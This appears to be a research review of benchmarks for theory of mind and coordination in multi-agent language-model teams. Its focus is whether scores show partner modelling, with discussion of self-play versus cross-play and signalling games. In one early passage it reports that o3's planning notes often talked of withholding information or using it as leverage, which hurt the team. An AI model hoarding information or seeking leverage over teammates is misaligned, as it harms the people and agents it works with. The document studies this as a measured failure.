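| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 69% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 37% |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 10% |

All eight average scores rose when the check was relaxed, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 completed nearly twice as many tasks. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was small enough that the margins of error overlap. No model reached the ceiling, even though the instructions included the best strategy.

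Another experiment by Yadav and colleagues suggests why. They let the system take over one side of the exchange, either making all the requests or answering them all. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86% of the ceiling when the system made its requests, but only 37% when it was told to make them itself. The model apparently had trouble carrying out the plan, not just thinking of it.

o3 had a different problem. It reached 95% of the ceiling when the system answered every request, but 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In the notes that the agents wrote before acting, 39% of o3's entries contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, although hoarding gained it nothing. A small bonus for each piece sent raised o3's total to 100 tasks, compared with 63 for the policy.

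Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, whose score fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when the system made the requests, although the model still answered 77% of them. Automating part of an agent's work should not make the team perform worse, so the automatic requests may have caused another problem, such as too many messages to handle.

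Both the policy experiment and EnactToM's ablation measure the effect of giving agents a plan, but Yadav and colleagues kept the environment the same and published results for each model. The average gain from their policy was about 14.5% of the ceiling, close to EnactToM's 16.8 points, but gains for individual models ranged from 2% to 38%. EnactToM's average could hide a similar range, with a leaked plan helping some models a lot and others hardly at all.

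## Does the score on clean tasks reveal whether an agent models its partner?

Even when an agent's secrets contain no plan, its score alone does not show whether it modelled its partner. Agents can fail because they did not consider what their partners knew, ran out of turns or forgot a rule, and they can succeed by modelling one another or through a habit that happens to suit the task.

### Seven models and a row of zeros

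Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task in EnactToM's standard and hard halves. They emphasise Pass^3, the share of tasks a model solves in all three runs, because they regard one success in three as luck. On the hard half, Pass^3 was 0.0% for every model, but the models averaged 45.0% on the literal theory-of-mind questions that agents answer after each episode. The researchers conclude that the models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use that knowledge.

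The 45.0% literal score is an average over single runs, while the 0.0% task score requires three passes in a row. The models passed an average of 5.2% of single runs on the hard half. If the literal answers must also be right three times in a row, that score falls to 16.4%. The gap is large by either standard, but it appears only on the hard half.

| Model | Standard half: runs passed | Standard half: literal score | Hard half: runs passed | Hard half: literal score |
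|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| **Average** | **18.7%** | **19.1%** | **5.2%** | **45.0%** |

On the standard half, the models were about as good at acting as at reporting. The two most successful, Gemini-Flash and Gemini-Pro, acted considerably better than they reported. If models in general could describe their partners' knowledge but not use it, the gap between reporting and acting should appear here too. About two-thirds of the change between the halves comes from higher literal scores on the hard tasks, and one-third from fewer passes. Juneja and colleagues don't explain why the questions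 became easier.

A model can do better at the physical goals than at the questions because the two may concern different facts. For example, a team can put a picture frame on the right cabinet even if one member doesn't know whether another knows that the fridge is open. An agent may also answer correctly after a failed run because of a message that arrived on the last turn, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent had the belief when it needed it.

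The zeros also come from fewer tasks than the benchmark's size suggests. Each half has 150 tasks, but the percentages fit a count of only 40 per half, with 22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive tasks. A model that scores zero on 40 tasks could still have a true Pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three attempts) of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 also had incomplete runs, and their missing attempts counted as failures.

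However, the few passes on the hard half do look like luck. The percentages imply 44 passes in 840 runs. There were only two cases of a model passing the same task more than once, which is about what we would expect if every run had the same 5% chance of passing, whatever the task. On the standard half, by contrast, Gemini-Flash solved 9 of the 40 tasks in all three runs, compared with the 3 we would expect if its passes had fallen on tasks at random. It could reliably do something on those tasks, but we can't tell what from the score.

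### Breeding tasks from failures

Low scores on the hard half are partly a result of how the tasks were made. Failures by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2 supplied 90% of the coding agent's examples, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also among the seven models tested. The hard half therefore came from a search for tasks that current models fail. Its scores show that such tasks exist and that a coding agent can produce them, but not how often the models would fail in ordinary teamwork.

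The stricter baseline step, which drops tasks that the target model passes with private secrets, also lowers scores even if the model never changes. Suppose a model passes half of the tasks in a pool 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, averaging 50%. If the designer runs each task once and drops those the model passes, one-tenth of the easy tasks and nine-tenths of the hard ones remain. The model's average on the remaining tasks is 18%, and its Pass^3 falls from 36.5% to 7.4%. Choosing the tasks with one group of models and reporting scores for another would avoid part of this effect.

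The selection of examples that models had failed probably doesn't account for all of the failures. None of the examples came from failures by Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash or o3, yet each of these models passed at most 7% of hard runs. DeepSeek-v3.2, whose failures did supply examples, had the highest score, although its lead is within the margin of error. The tasks seem to contain difficulties that many models share.

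Models released since the study might do better, but their scores are not public. Juneja and colleagues do not keep a leaderboard with their code, and their ICML 2026 abstract repeats the results for the original seven models.

### What went wrong in forty failed runs

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs to identify these difficulties and attributed 37 of the failures (93%) to "epistemic coordination breakdowns". They list five kinds of breakdown but give counts for only three, which add up to 19.

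| What the agent did | Runs | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a crucial fact too late | 7 | It put its own jobs first or was saving its message |
| Completed an action but did not tell the teammate who had to know | 8 | It was still busy with an unfinished physical job |
| Wasted scarce messages | 4 | It forgot whom it was allowed to message |
| Asked a teammate to do something impossible | Not given | It did not look back at the room restrictions |
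| Sabotaged the shared goal or revealed a private one | Not given | It valued its private objective, or openness, more than the researchers expected |

The picture-frame run in which agent 0 sent the cabinet's number too late shows how difficult it is to choose between these explanations:

1. **Turns 1 to 4.** Agent 0, the only agent that knows the frame belongs on cabinet 43, looks for objects and walks between rooms without sending a message.
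2. **Turn 5.** Agent 1 asks agent 2 to fetch the frame from the closet and put it on cabinet 40, which is a guess.
3. **Turns 6 to 9.** Agent 2 collects the frame and takes it to cabinet 40. Agent 0 is meanwhile opening a chest of drawers.
4. **Turn 10.** Agent 2 puts the frame on cabinet 40.
5. **Turns 12 and 13.** Agent 2 tells agent 1 that the frame is in place and asks whether the other jobs are finished. Agent 1 replies that all the goals are complete.
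6. **Turn 16.** Agent 0 asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43. The episode is about to end, and the frame stays where it is.

Juneja and colleagues think that agent 0 failed to foresee that agent 1 would guess. They may be right, but agent 0 might instead have known that nobody else had the number and decided to finish its own jobs first, not realising how little time was left. It might also have been saving its message for something more important, or waiting for somebody to ask. The log would look the same until turn 16 in all of these cases.

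Agent 1 made a different kind of mistake. It misjudged its own knowledge and presented a guess as an instruction. Its estimate of what agent 2 could do seems reasonable, since it chose a teammate that could enter both the closet and the kitchen. Agent 2 had no reason to doubt the number, and even an agent that knew exactly which rooms agent 1 could enter might have accepted it.

The second kind of failure in the table is even harder to connect with the score. In one run, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammate who had to know. Its silence can't have made the run fail, because only the physical goals count and the fridge was open. In its last message, the agent said it still needed to find a bottle, which is a more likely cause. In another run, an agent holding a pair of spectacles asked a teammate to place them in a room that the agent itself could not enter. It never put them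 down for the teammate to pick up, and eventually left them on the wrong surface. Juneja and colleagues note that the physical steps broke down before the agents got to sharing knowledge.

In the example of a wasted message, agent 3, one of four agents, knew that a glass belonged on table 18 and could message only agent 1. It tried to send the table number to agent 0, and the system replied that it could contact only agent 1. Agent 3 then used its message to tell agent 1 that a chest needed closing, and later tried to reach agent 0 again. It had picked out the right fact, but it ignored the error message and missed the possibility that agent 1 could pass the number on. Ignoring the error is a mistake about the rules of the task, but overlooking agent 1 as a go-between may reflect a poor model of that agent.

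Private objectives raise a different problem, because what counts as a mistake depends on what the agent wants. In one run, an agent announced on its first turn that its private objective was to have the fridge closed, which conflicted with the shared goal. A teammate replied that it had the same objective. Juneja and colleagues treat the announcement as a failure to anticipate that others could block the private goal. But an agent that cares more about the shared goal has a good reason to mention the conflict early, and training often encourages language models to be open.

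### Asking the agent at the right moment

A tester could narrow down the explanations for the late message by copying agent 0 at turn 4 and asking the copy whether either teammate knows where the frame belongs. The original agent continues without seeing the question, because the question might remind it to send the number. If the copy wrongly answers that a teammate knows, agent 0 probably had a faulty model of its partners. If the copy answers correctly and the original still stays silent, agent 0 could work out what its partners lacked but didn't act on it.

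The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this second pattern the knowing-doing gap, in which a model's verbal predictions do not consistently guide its actions. People show a similar gap. Juneja and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr in which adults had full access to a partner's perspective but still fell back on their own when the task was demanding. A zero on the hard half therefore does not prove that an agent lacks a model of its partner.

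The audit also needs a comparison with successful runs. If agents shared crucial facts late in 7 of 40 failures and just as often in successful runs, lateness would not explain why runs failed. Gemini-Flash alone passed 51 runs on the standard half, so there were plenty of successes to read. Comparing them with failures on the same tasks would be especially useful, because the agents would have had the same rooms, objects and secrets.

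### Could a fixed habit pass?

A pass is no easier to interpret than a failure. The picture-frame task has an epistemic depth of three, but the knowledge part of its goal does not affect the pass rate. To pass, the team only has to get the cabinet's number to whoever is carrying the frame and do a few simpler jobs. The judges check that the physical goal is non-trivial without the knowledge part, but they don't require that goal to need reasoning at the same depth. This may be why Juneja and colleagues found that models struggled at every depth.

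Agents could have solved the picture-frame problem without considering what anyone else knew, simply by sending their most specific fact at once. On the first turn, agent 0 would send the cabinet's number and agent 1 would send the frame's location. If both messages went to agent 2, it could fetch the frame and put it in the right place with plenty of time to spare.

Pass^3 would not expose such a habit. It discounts lucky passes, but an agent that always sends its most specific fact behaves consistently, so it would score well wherever the habit works. An agent that reasons about its partner afresh in each run might score lower because it sometimes reasons badly.

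How far the habit would get depends on which of the coding agent's five patterns a task contains.

| Pattern | Would "send your most specific fact at once" work? |
|---|---|
| **Delegation:** only one teammate can act on the news | Yes, if the agent can afford to tell everyone |
| **Sequencing:** the right order depends on what a teammate already knows | Only if the fact is available at the start and does not change |
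| **Relay:** the agent cannot reach the person who needs the fact | Yes, if everyone also forwards what they receive and there is only one route |
| **Information-gated action:** the right action depends on a fact that another agent holds | Usually, if the holder has only one important fact |
| **Mixed motives:** private objectives affect how useful or reliable a teammate is | Yes, unless a teammate misuses the fact or undoes the work |

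Delegation should require an agent to work out which teammate can use a fact. But in most tasks each agent has only two teammates. With the doubled message budget, even an agent that had one message in the feasibility run can send the fact to both, if the rules let it reach them. Some published transcripts also show messages addressed to the whole team, which would make choosing a recipient unnecessary.

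Sequencing is harder to solve by habit. In the fridge task from the start of this report, if A simply reported what it saw, it would say on its first turn that the door was shut and have no message left when the door opened. A better rule would be "report a fact when it changes", but this could also waste the message if several things change. An agent that knows what B is waiting for can stay silent until it happens.

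Agents can complete a relay without modelling their partners, even when a fact has to pass through several of them. If each agent can contact only the next one in a chain, the rule "forward whatever you receive" gets the fact to the end. The agents need a partner model only when they have a choice of routes, or when their budget is too small to forward everything. To test for this, a designer could give the sender two possible intermediaries, one of which has already used up its messages, and make sure that the sender could have noticed this.

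The habit works most easily on information-gated actions, especially because secrets identify objects exactly. A secret such as "the frame belongs on cabinet 43" stands out from general information about rooms and rules. The task would be harder if each agent had several equally specific facts and only one mattered to a given teammate. The habit can also fail when agents have mixed motives, since an agent that tells a teammate to open the fridge may find it closed again at the end.

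Because the judges mark down pure relay tasks, the benchmark may contain fewer easy cases than this analysis suggests. The best way to find out would be to script the habit, with a program that sends each agent's most specific fact on the first turn and forwards anything that arrives, while the language model does the walking, carrying and opening. If these teams passed nearly as often as teams that wrote their own messages, the pass rate would be a poor measure of partner modelling. Tasks that the scripted teams consistently failed would be more informative, provided a team with better-chosen messages could pass them. Juneja and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

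*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) compares four versions of a game in which two players move objects into bins, and each knows only some of the rules about where objects belong. Players can only volunteer facts in the first version, can only share facts when their partner asks in the second, can do both in the third, and can exchange nothing in the fourth.

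In the version with questions, the player who holds a fact doesn't have to work out that its partner needs it, because the partner asks. The partner still has to notice what it doesn't know. If a household team did just as well under this restriction, its success would not depend on agents volunteering the right facts. Success in the version without questions would be more relevant to partner modelling, although an agent that volunteers everything out of habit could also succeed.

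### Telling agents to predict their partners

If good teamwork depended on explicit partner models, telling agents to think about their partner's next move might be expected to help. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this with a robot and a simulated human working on 1,000 household tasks. Both agents ran on the same language model but planned separately, and they could not send each other messages. The researchers switched three features on and off independently, which gave eight conditions:

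- **Partner's state:** when both agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.
- **Object knowledge:** when the agents are in the same room, the system combines their records of where objects are.
- **Prediction:** before choosing an action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

The study tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and two versions of Llama 3.1. Seeing the partner's state mainly reduced wasted work. The share of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek and from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini, while success rates rose by only about one percentage point. Combining object knowledge shortened episodes by about a quarter for both models but barely affected their success.

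The instruction to predict lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, each between the same model with and without it. The table gives the results for the two strongest models.

| What the agents could see or share | DeepSeek: no prediction | DeepSeek: with prediction | Gemini: no prediction | Gemini: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Object knowledge | 82.2% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 75.8% |
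| Partner's state | 83.6% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |

Agents told to think about their partners mentioned them in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, up from 10% to 53%. But Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents relied too readily on their predictions of what their partners would do. An agent that expects its partner to move the plates may leave them alone, and if the partner does something else, nobody moves them. This fits the finding that wasted work usually fell along with the success rate, since agents were more likely to leave a job to each other than to do it twice.

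The predictions were also poor. The researchers first counted a prediction as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. When they counted only the next action, accuracy at naming the type of action fell by more than a third on average. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models named the wrong type more than half the time. A tester using the more generous score could mistake an agent that recognises its partner's current action for one that anticipates the next.

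Across models, too, better prediction did not mean more success. With neither extra source of information, DeepSeek's robot correctly predicted the human's type of action 27.9% of the time, and the smaller Llama model's robot 31.8%. Yet DeepSeek's team completed 75.2% of its tasks, compared with 55.0% for the smaller Llama's team. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded mostly because it planned its own work well, so a high score in these tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent models its partner.

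Partner models could still be useful despite this result. The instruction was to predict the partner's next action, not what the partner knew, and it included a list of the partner's possible actions, which made the prompt longer. Each condition also had only one run per task, although a drop in 15 of 16 comparisons is unlikely to be chance. For DeepSeek, the drop from adding prediction shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points as the agents received more information, so better-informed predictions did less harm. The tasks may have offered few situations in which anticipating the partner was better than reacting to it.

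### Coordinating without knowing that a partner exists

Agents can also coordinate without forming any view about a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place to store notes. Two agents needed each other's results, but the instructions never mentioned other agents and described the store as part of the agent's own workspace.

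In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and another had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. Each looked in the store, found it empty, saved its own result under the name used in the problem, and looked again. The first agent found that C_A was 39, multiplied it by its own result of 34, and submitted 1,326. The second did the same with C_B.

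With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials in the final version of the experiment. A second researcher, who rebuilt the set-up from a written protocol without seeing the original system, got 47 of 50. If the instructions had told the agents that they were a team, a tester might well have taken these scores as evidence that the agents understood what their partners needed.

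Much of the success depended on the clause at the end of one general instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed it, the number of trials in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the set-up. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but none listed its contents again after their partner had written something. They also saved their own results less often, in 28 of 50 trials in one version and 23 of 50 in the other, instead of all 50.

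The researchers then gave each agent a store that only it could see, without changing the instructions. Joint success fell to zero, which confirms that the agents had been passing answers through the shared store. But the gpt-6-astra agents in the pair still saved their results in all 50 trials. This shows that they didn't need to know of a partner to have a reason to write, and the simplest explanation is that they were keeping notes for themselves. It doesn't show that they would ignore a partner they knew about, because they couldn't tell whether their store was shared or private.

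The agents' written reasoning supports this. In the original set-up, Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the reasoning of 381 agents from the interdependent pairs that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 explicitly mentioned another party, and none of the 100 gpt-6-astra agents did. They treated C_A as a missing value to look up, and because the problem supplied the name, both agents used the same label without having to agree on it.

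Other models failed for reasons that had little to do with partners. Claude-sonnet-5 almost never succeeded when the store began empty, because its agents rarely saved their results. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, the model succeeded in 48 of 50 trials in the original set-up and all 50 in the rebuilt one. A tester who saw only the low score might have concluded that the model could not use information from a partner.

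The effect of the clause was less consistent for gpt-5.4-mini. Removing it cut the number of trials with a shared read from 33 to 11 out of 50 in the original set-up, but made no clear difference in the rebuilt one, where formatting errors had eliminated many trials. The problems were also much simpler than household tasks, and every agent in a trial was a copy of the same model. Even so, a secret-quality check would probably miss this clause, which had a large effect on gpt-6-astra. The check looks for plans in the agents' secrets, but the clause is in the general instructions and does not say whom to contact or what to tell them. A tester could discover its effect only by deleting it and rerunning the task.

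## What happens when the partner changes?

The agents that passed answers through a shared store were copies of one model, as were the members of most other teams in these experiments. Copies share the same training, so they tend to have the same habits, and a team of them can succeed simply because those habits fit together.

Suppose A, which announces open doors out of habit, works with a B from another developer. This B trained in homes where people mention an open fridge only when they want someone to shut it. A sees the open door and sends "the fridge is open". B puts the tray down in the hall, goes into the kitchen and shuts the fridge.

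Neither agent's secrets contain a plan, so this task would pass a secret-quality check. A might also succeed at it every time when paired with a copy of itself. To find out whether A relies on a convention, a tester has to pair it with a partner that doesn't share that convention.

Agent A could still succeed here if it has a good model of its partner. If it isn't sure how B will take a remark about the fridge, it can send "the fridge is open, so bring the tray in now", which works with both kinds of partner.

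### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent works with a copy of itself, and in cross-play it works with an independently made partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies the hardest version of cross-play, called zero-shot coordination, in which the agents have never worked together and cannot agree on anything beforehand.

Their simplest example has two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are all alike, the strangers match one time in ten. Now suppose that one lever is worth only 0.9. If both players choose at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points, but they can both single out the odd lever and score 0.9 every time. Agents that train with copies of themselves instead settle on one of the levers worth a full point, which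 works in training but fails with a partner that settled on a different one.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a limited supply of hints. Each hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
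|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with a training partner are almost identical, so nobody could have used them to predict which agents would cope with a stranger. In one failing pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

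Other-play prevents many codes of this kind by shuffling the colour names separately for each player during training, so that a code that depends on one particular colour stops working. This raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points, even though the agents were given no information about the partners they would meet and each agent's strategy was fixed before the game began. A good cross-play score is therefore evidence that an agent doesn't depend on a private code, but much weaker evidence that it models its partner.

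The result also depends on how different the new partner is. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. One, trained by self-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other, trained with other-play, averaged 15.75 with people. A tester who had tried the self-play agent only with those similar agents would have thought it worked well with new partners.

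### The value of a signal to a stranger

The cat-and-dog game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models is small enough to solve exactly. Signalling with the light carries no penalty, removing the wall carries a 5-point penalty, and Bob's guess wins or loses 10 points. Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. If Bob always guesses, the expected value of signalling is:

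10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

| Alice's choice | Bob shares her code | Bob uses the opposite code | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal with the light** | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Remove the wall** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **End the game** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Signalling is better than removing the wall only if q is above 75%. Without any evidence about Bob's code, Alice has no reason to put q above 50%. A sensible Bob who sees only the light is in the same position, so he should decline to guess, and signalling then scores half a point.

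Self-play ranks two versions of Alice in the wrong order for play with strangers. An Alice that always uses the same code scores 10 with a copy of itself, while one that always removes the wall scores 5. With strangers who are equally likely to use either code, the Alice that uses a code averages 0, while the one that removes the wall still scores 5.

Hayler and colleagues told the agents that they would play with independently made partners and should aim for a high score in those games. Many leading models signalled anyway. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall, depending on how much reasoning the researchers let them do first.

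| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these models, especially Claude Opus 5, but it hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models were more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist if they were allowed to reason more. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both far smaller than the leading models, removed the wall almost every time.

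GPT-5.2 did so in about 75% of trials, until the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. A copy might share its idea of the natural code, so signalling could have made sense. But GPT-5.2 modelled even this partner poorly. As Alice, it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. This strategy averages about zero with any partner that guesses, including a copy of GPT-5.2.

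Hayler and colleagues don't attribute every failure to poor reasoning about partners. A model may overlook the lack of a shared code, but they also noticed a strong reluctance to give up the 5 points. A tester could investigate this by changing the penalty. If removing the wall loses c points, signalling is better only when q is above 1 − c/20. With a 1-point penalty, an Alice that still signals is acting as if it were more than 95% sure of Bob's code, and it is very unlikely to be signalling to save the point.

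A good score is also ambiguous, because an agent can earn it without thinking about Bob. The rule "always remove the wall" earns 5 points with any partner that can tell a cat from a dog.

### When strangers share a convention

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that could play either role. Each program averaged 9.75 when it played both roles itself. When programs by different models played together, the average was −0.51, worse than if Alice had ended every game immediately.

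The choice of partner again made a large difference. Programs that Gemini 3 Pro had written on separate occasions scored a perfect 10 together, but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's separately written programs averaged −7.50 even with each other, although this figure comes from only three pairs. Testing each model only with its own programs would therefore have revealed Claude's problem but missed Gemini's.

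A partner from another company may also have the same habits. In a small card game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when paired. The models had independently matched the letters and numbers in order, using action A for card 1 and action C for card 2. This is a good way to coordinate, but it works because the models share a convention, so the score doesn't show that any of them considered its partner.

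Giving the players their instructions in different languages can break such a convention. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat), so players who rely on alphabetical order will choose opposite codes. As with the apes' goggles, the test works best when the agent cannot have learned in advance how its partner will behave.

### Agreeing on principles instead of codes

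Developers who cannot agree on a code for every situation might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call a shared text of such advice a coordination-friendly definition. In the version they wrote by hand, they instruct an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signalling code that could be swapped for an equally good one, or a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse.

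The researchers tested it on four models in all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob, with five games for each. Without the advice, the average score for pairs of different models was about 2.9, though five games are too few to compare individual pairs. With the advice, all 80 games ended with the safe score of 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games was less reliable than giving them the advice.

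The advice also helped programs work with partners written by other models. Their average cross-play score rose from −0.51 to 4.46, while their average self-play score fell from 9.75 to 5.50. Most of the gap disappeared, partly because the programs gave up codes that had worked well in self-play. In most of the other games, however, the advice did not narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

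This advice is less specific than a prescribed protocol because it doesn't mention the wall, the light or Bob, but it still gives Alice much of the reasoning. To follow it, she only has to notice that her code is arbitrary, which she can do without estimating what Bob believes. If a benchmark put such advice in every agent's general instructions, a check on the secrets would not detect it, and higher scores would be weak evidence that agents model their partners better.

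In a ten-round version of the game, the advice lowered the agents' scores. Removing the wall every round earns 50 points. Players can earn more if Alice keeps to one code. Bob can then guess in the first round, learn from the result whether he was right, and earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds. The first guess earns nothing on average, so the expected total is 90. Without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 when playing with copies of themselves. With the advice, both averaged exactly 50 because they kept removing the wall and never formed a convention.

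### Adapting to a very simple partner

Riemer and colleagues argue that a test of theory of mind should measure whether an agent learns about its partner over repeated rounds. In their view, most benchmarks don't measure this because they borrow from tests for humans. Researchers expect a person who correctly predicts someone's behaviour to reason consistently when acting, but they cannot assume this of current language models.

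Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds with a partner that always chooses "left", and the agent scores a point for each round in which it makes the same choice. The agent correctly predicts "left" whenever a tester asks, but it alternates between left and right when it plays. Its prediction error is zero, so its literal theory of mind looks perfect. But it scores only 10 of a possible 20 points, and this regret of 10 shows that its functional theory of mind is poor.

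Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap in many open-source models, which could be good at predicting their partners but struggled to adapt to them, even when the partners followed very simple policies. Difficulty predicting such simple partners is unlikely to explain the failures.

Success would be less informative in the example, because an agent that copies its partner's last choice would earn at least 19 points without knowing what the partner knows or wants. The tester could then switch to a partner that chooses left only when it has seen a red card, and let the agent see whether the partner looked. Copying would no longer work, although a longer rule about red cards would.

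### Choosing a hint for one listener

The word game Decrypto requires an agent to consider two listeners who know different things. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for each matching keyword. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an opponent, Eve, then guess the code separately. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees the correct code after every turn and can gradually work out what each digit stands for.

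Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to someone who knows the keywords and obscure to someone who doesn't.

A pair of players can do well by sharing a convention. Two simple programs choose and interpret hints using a table of word similarities, which is GloVe for one program and Word2Vec for the other. When playing Alice, the program picks a hint from the words closest to the keyword, and when playing Bob, it matches the hint to the nearest keyword. When both players use the same table, they do better than any of the language models that Lupu and colleagues tested as teams. They can even use very obscure hints, which Eve finds hard to interpret. In GloVe, for instance, "oil" is the fiftieth-closest word to "fire".

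In Word2Vec, "oil" isn't among the thousand closest words. When the players use different tables and choose from more than 128 words per keyword, most games end because Bob guesses wrong. The programs did not estimate what a partner would understand, and their excellent self-play scores depended entirely on both players using the same table.

The language models showed no such gap between self-play and cross-play. A model playing with itself could in principle have predicted exactly how its partner would read a hint, and the lack of a gap suggests that the models did not do this. It does not mean that they were good at modelling unfamiliar partners.

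Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games by human teams and replayed them with the same human hints but a different Bob. The maximum number of wrong guesses was 20, two per game.

| Bob | Wrong guesses in ten games | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% |
| Either word-similarity program | 20 | 0% |

Ten games is a small sample, and the human Alice could not adjust her hints to the new Bob, as she might have in a live game. The models are also old. But the complete failure of the two programs shows that a human partner can reveal serious weaknesses in an agent that looks excellent in self-play.

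Another experiment comes closer to testing a partner model directly. After Alice had chosen her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Nearly all the models predicted that Eve would get the code right on almost every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random and has a one-in-24 chance of being right. Apparently they reasoned as if Eve knew the keywords, and reminding them that she didn't made no difference.

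If Alice had expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen different hints. Either her stated prediction was not what she believed when she chose the hints, or she believed it and failed to act on it. The older Llama 3.1-70B avoided this mistake more often than newer reasoning models. The ICML 2026 abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still reports that state-of-the-art reasoning models do worse than older ones on these tasks.

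### When copies fail to work together

Knowing how an agent performs alone and with a copy of itself helps a tester judge whether a new partner caused a failure. Davidson and colleagues tested agents in all three conditions using 6×6 mazes. Two agents each see a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. In the solo condition, one agent gets both half-maps, so it must combine the same information but doesn't need to communicate.

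The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal after the last valid move. A team scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it gets no closer. Half of the 32 models could solve the full maze almost perfectly alone, but nearly all did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. Since it appears in self-play, an unfamiliar partner cannot be the cause.

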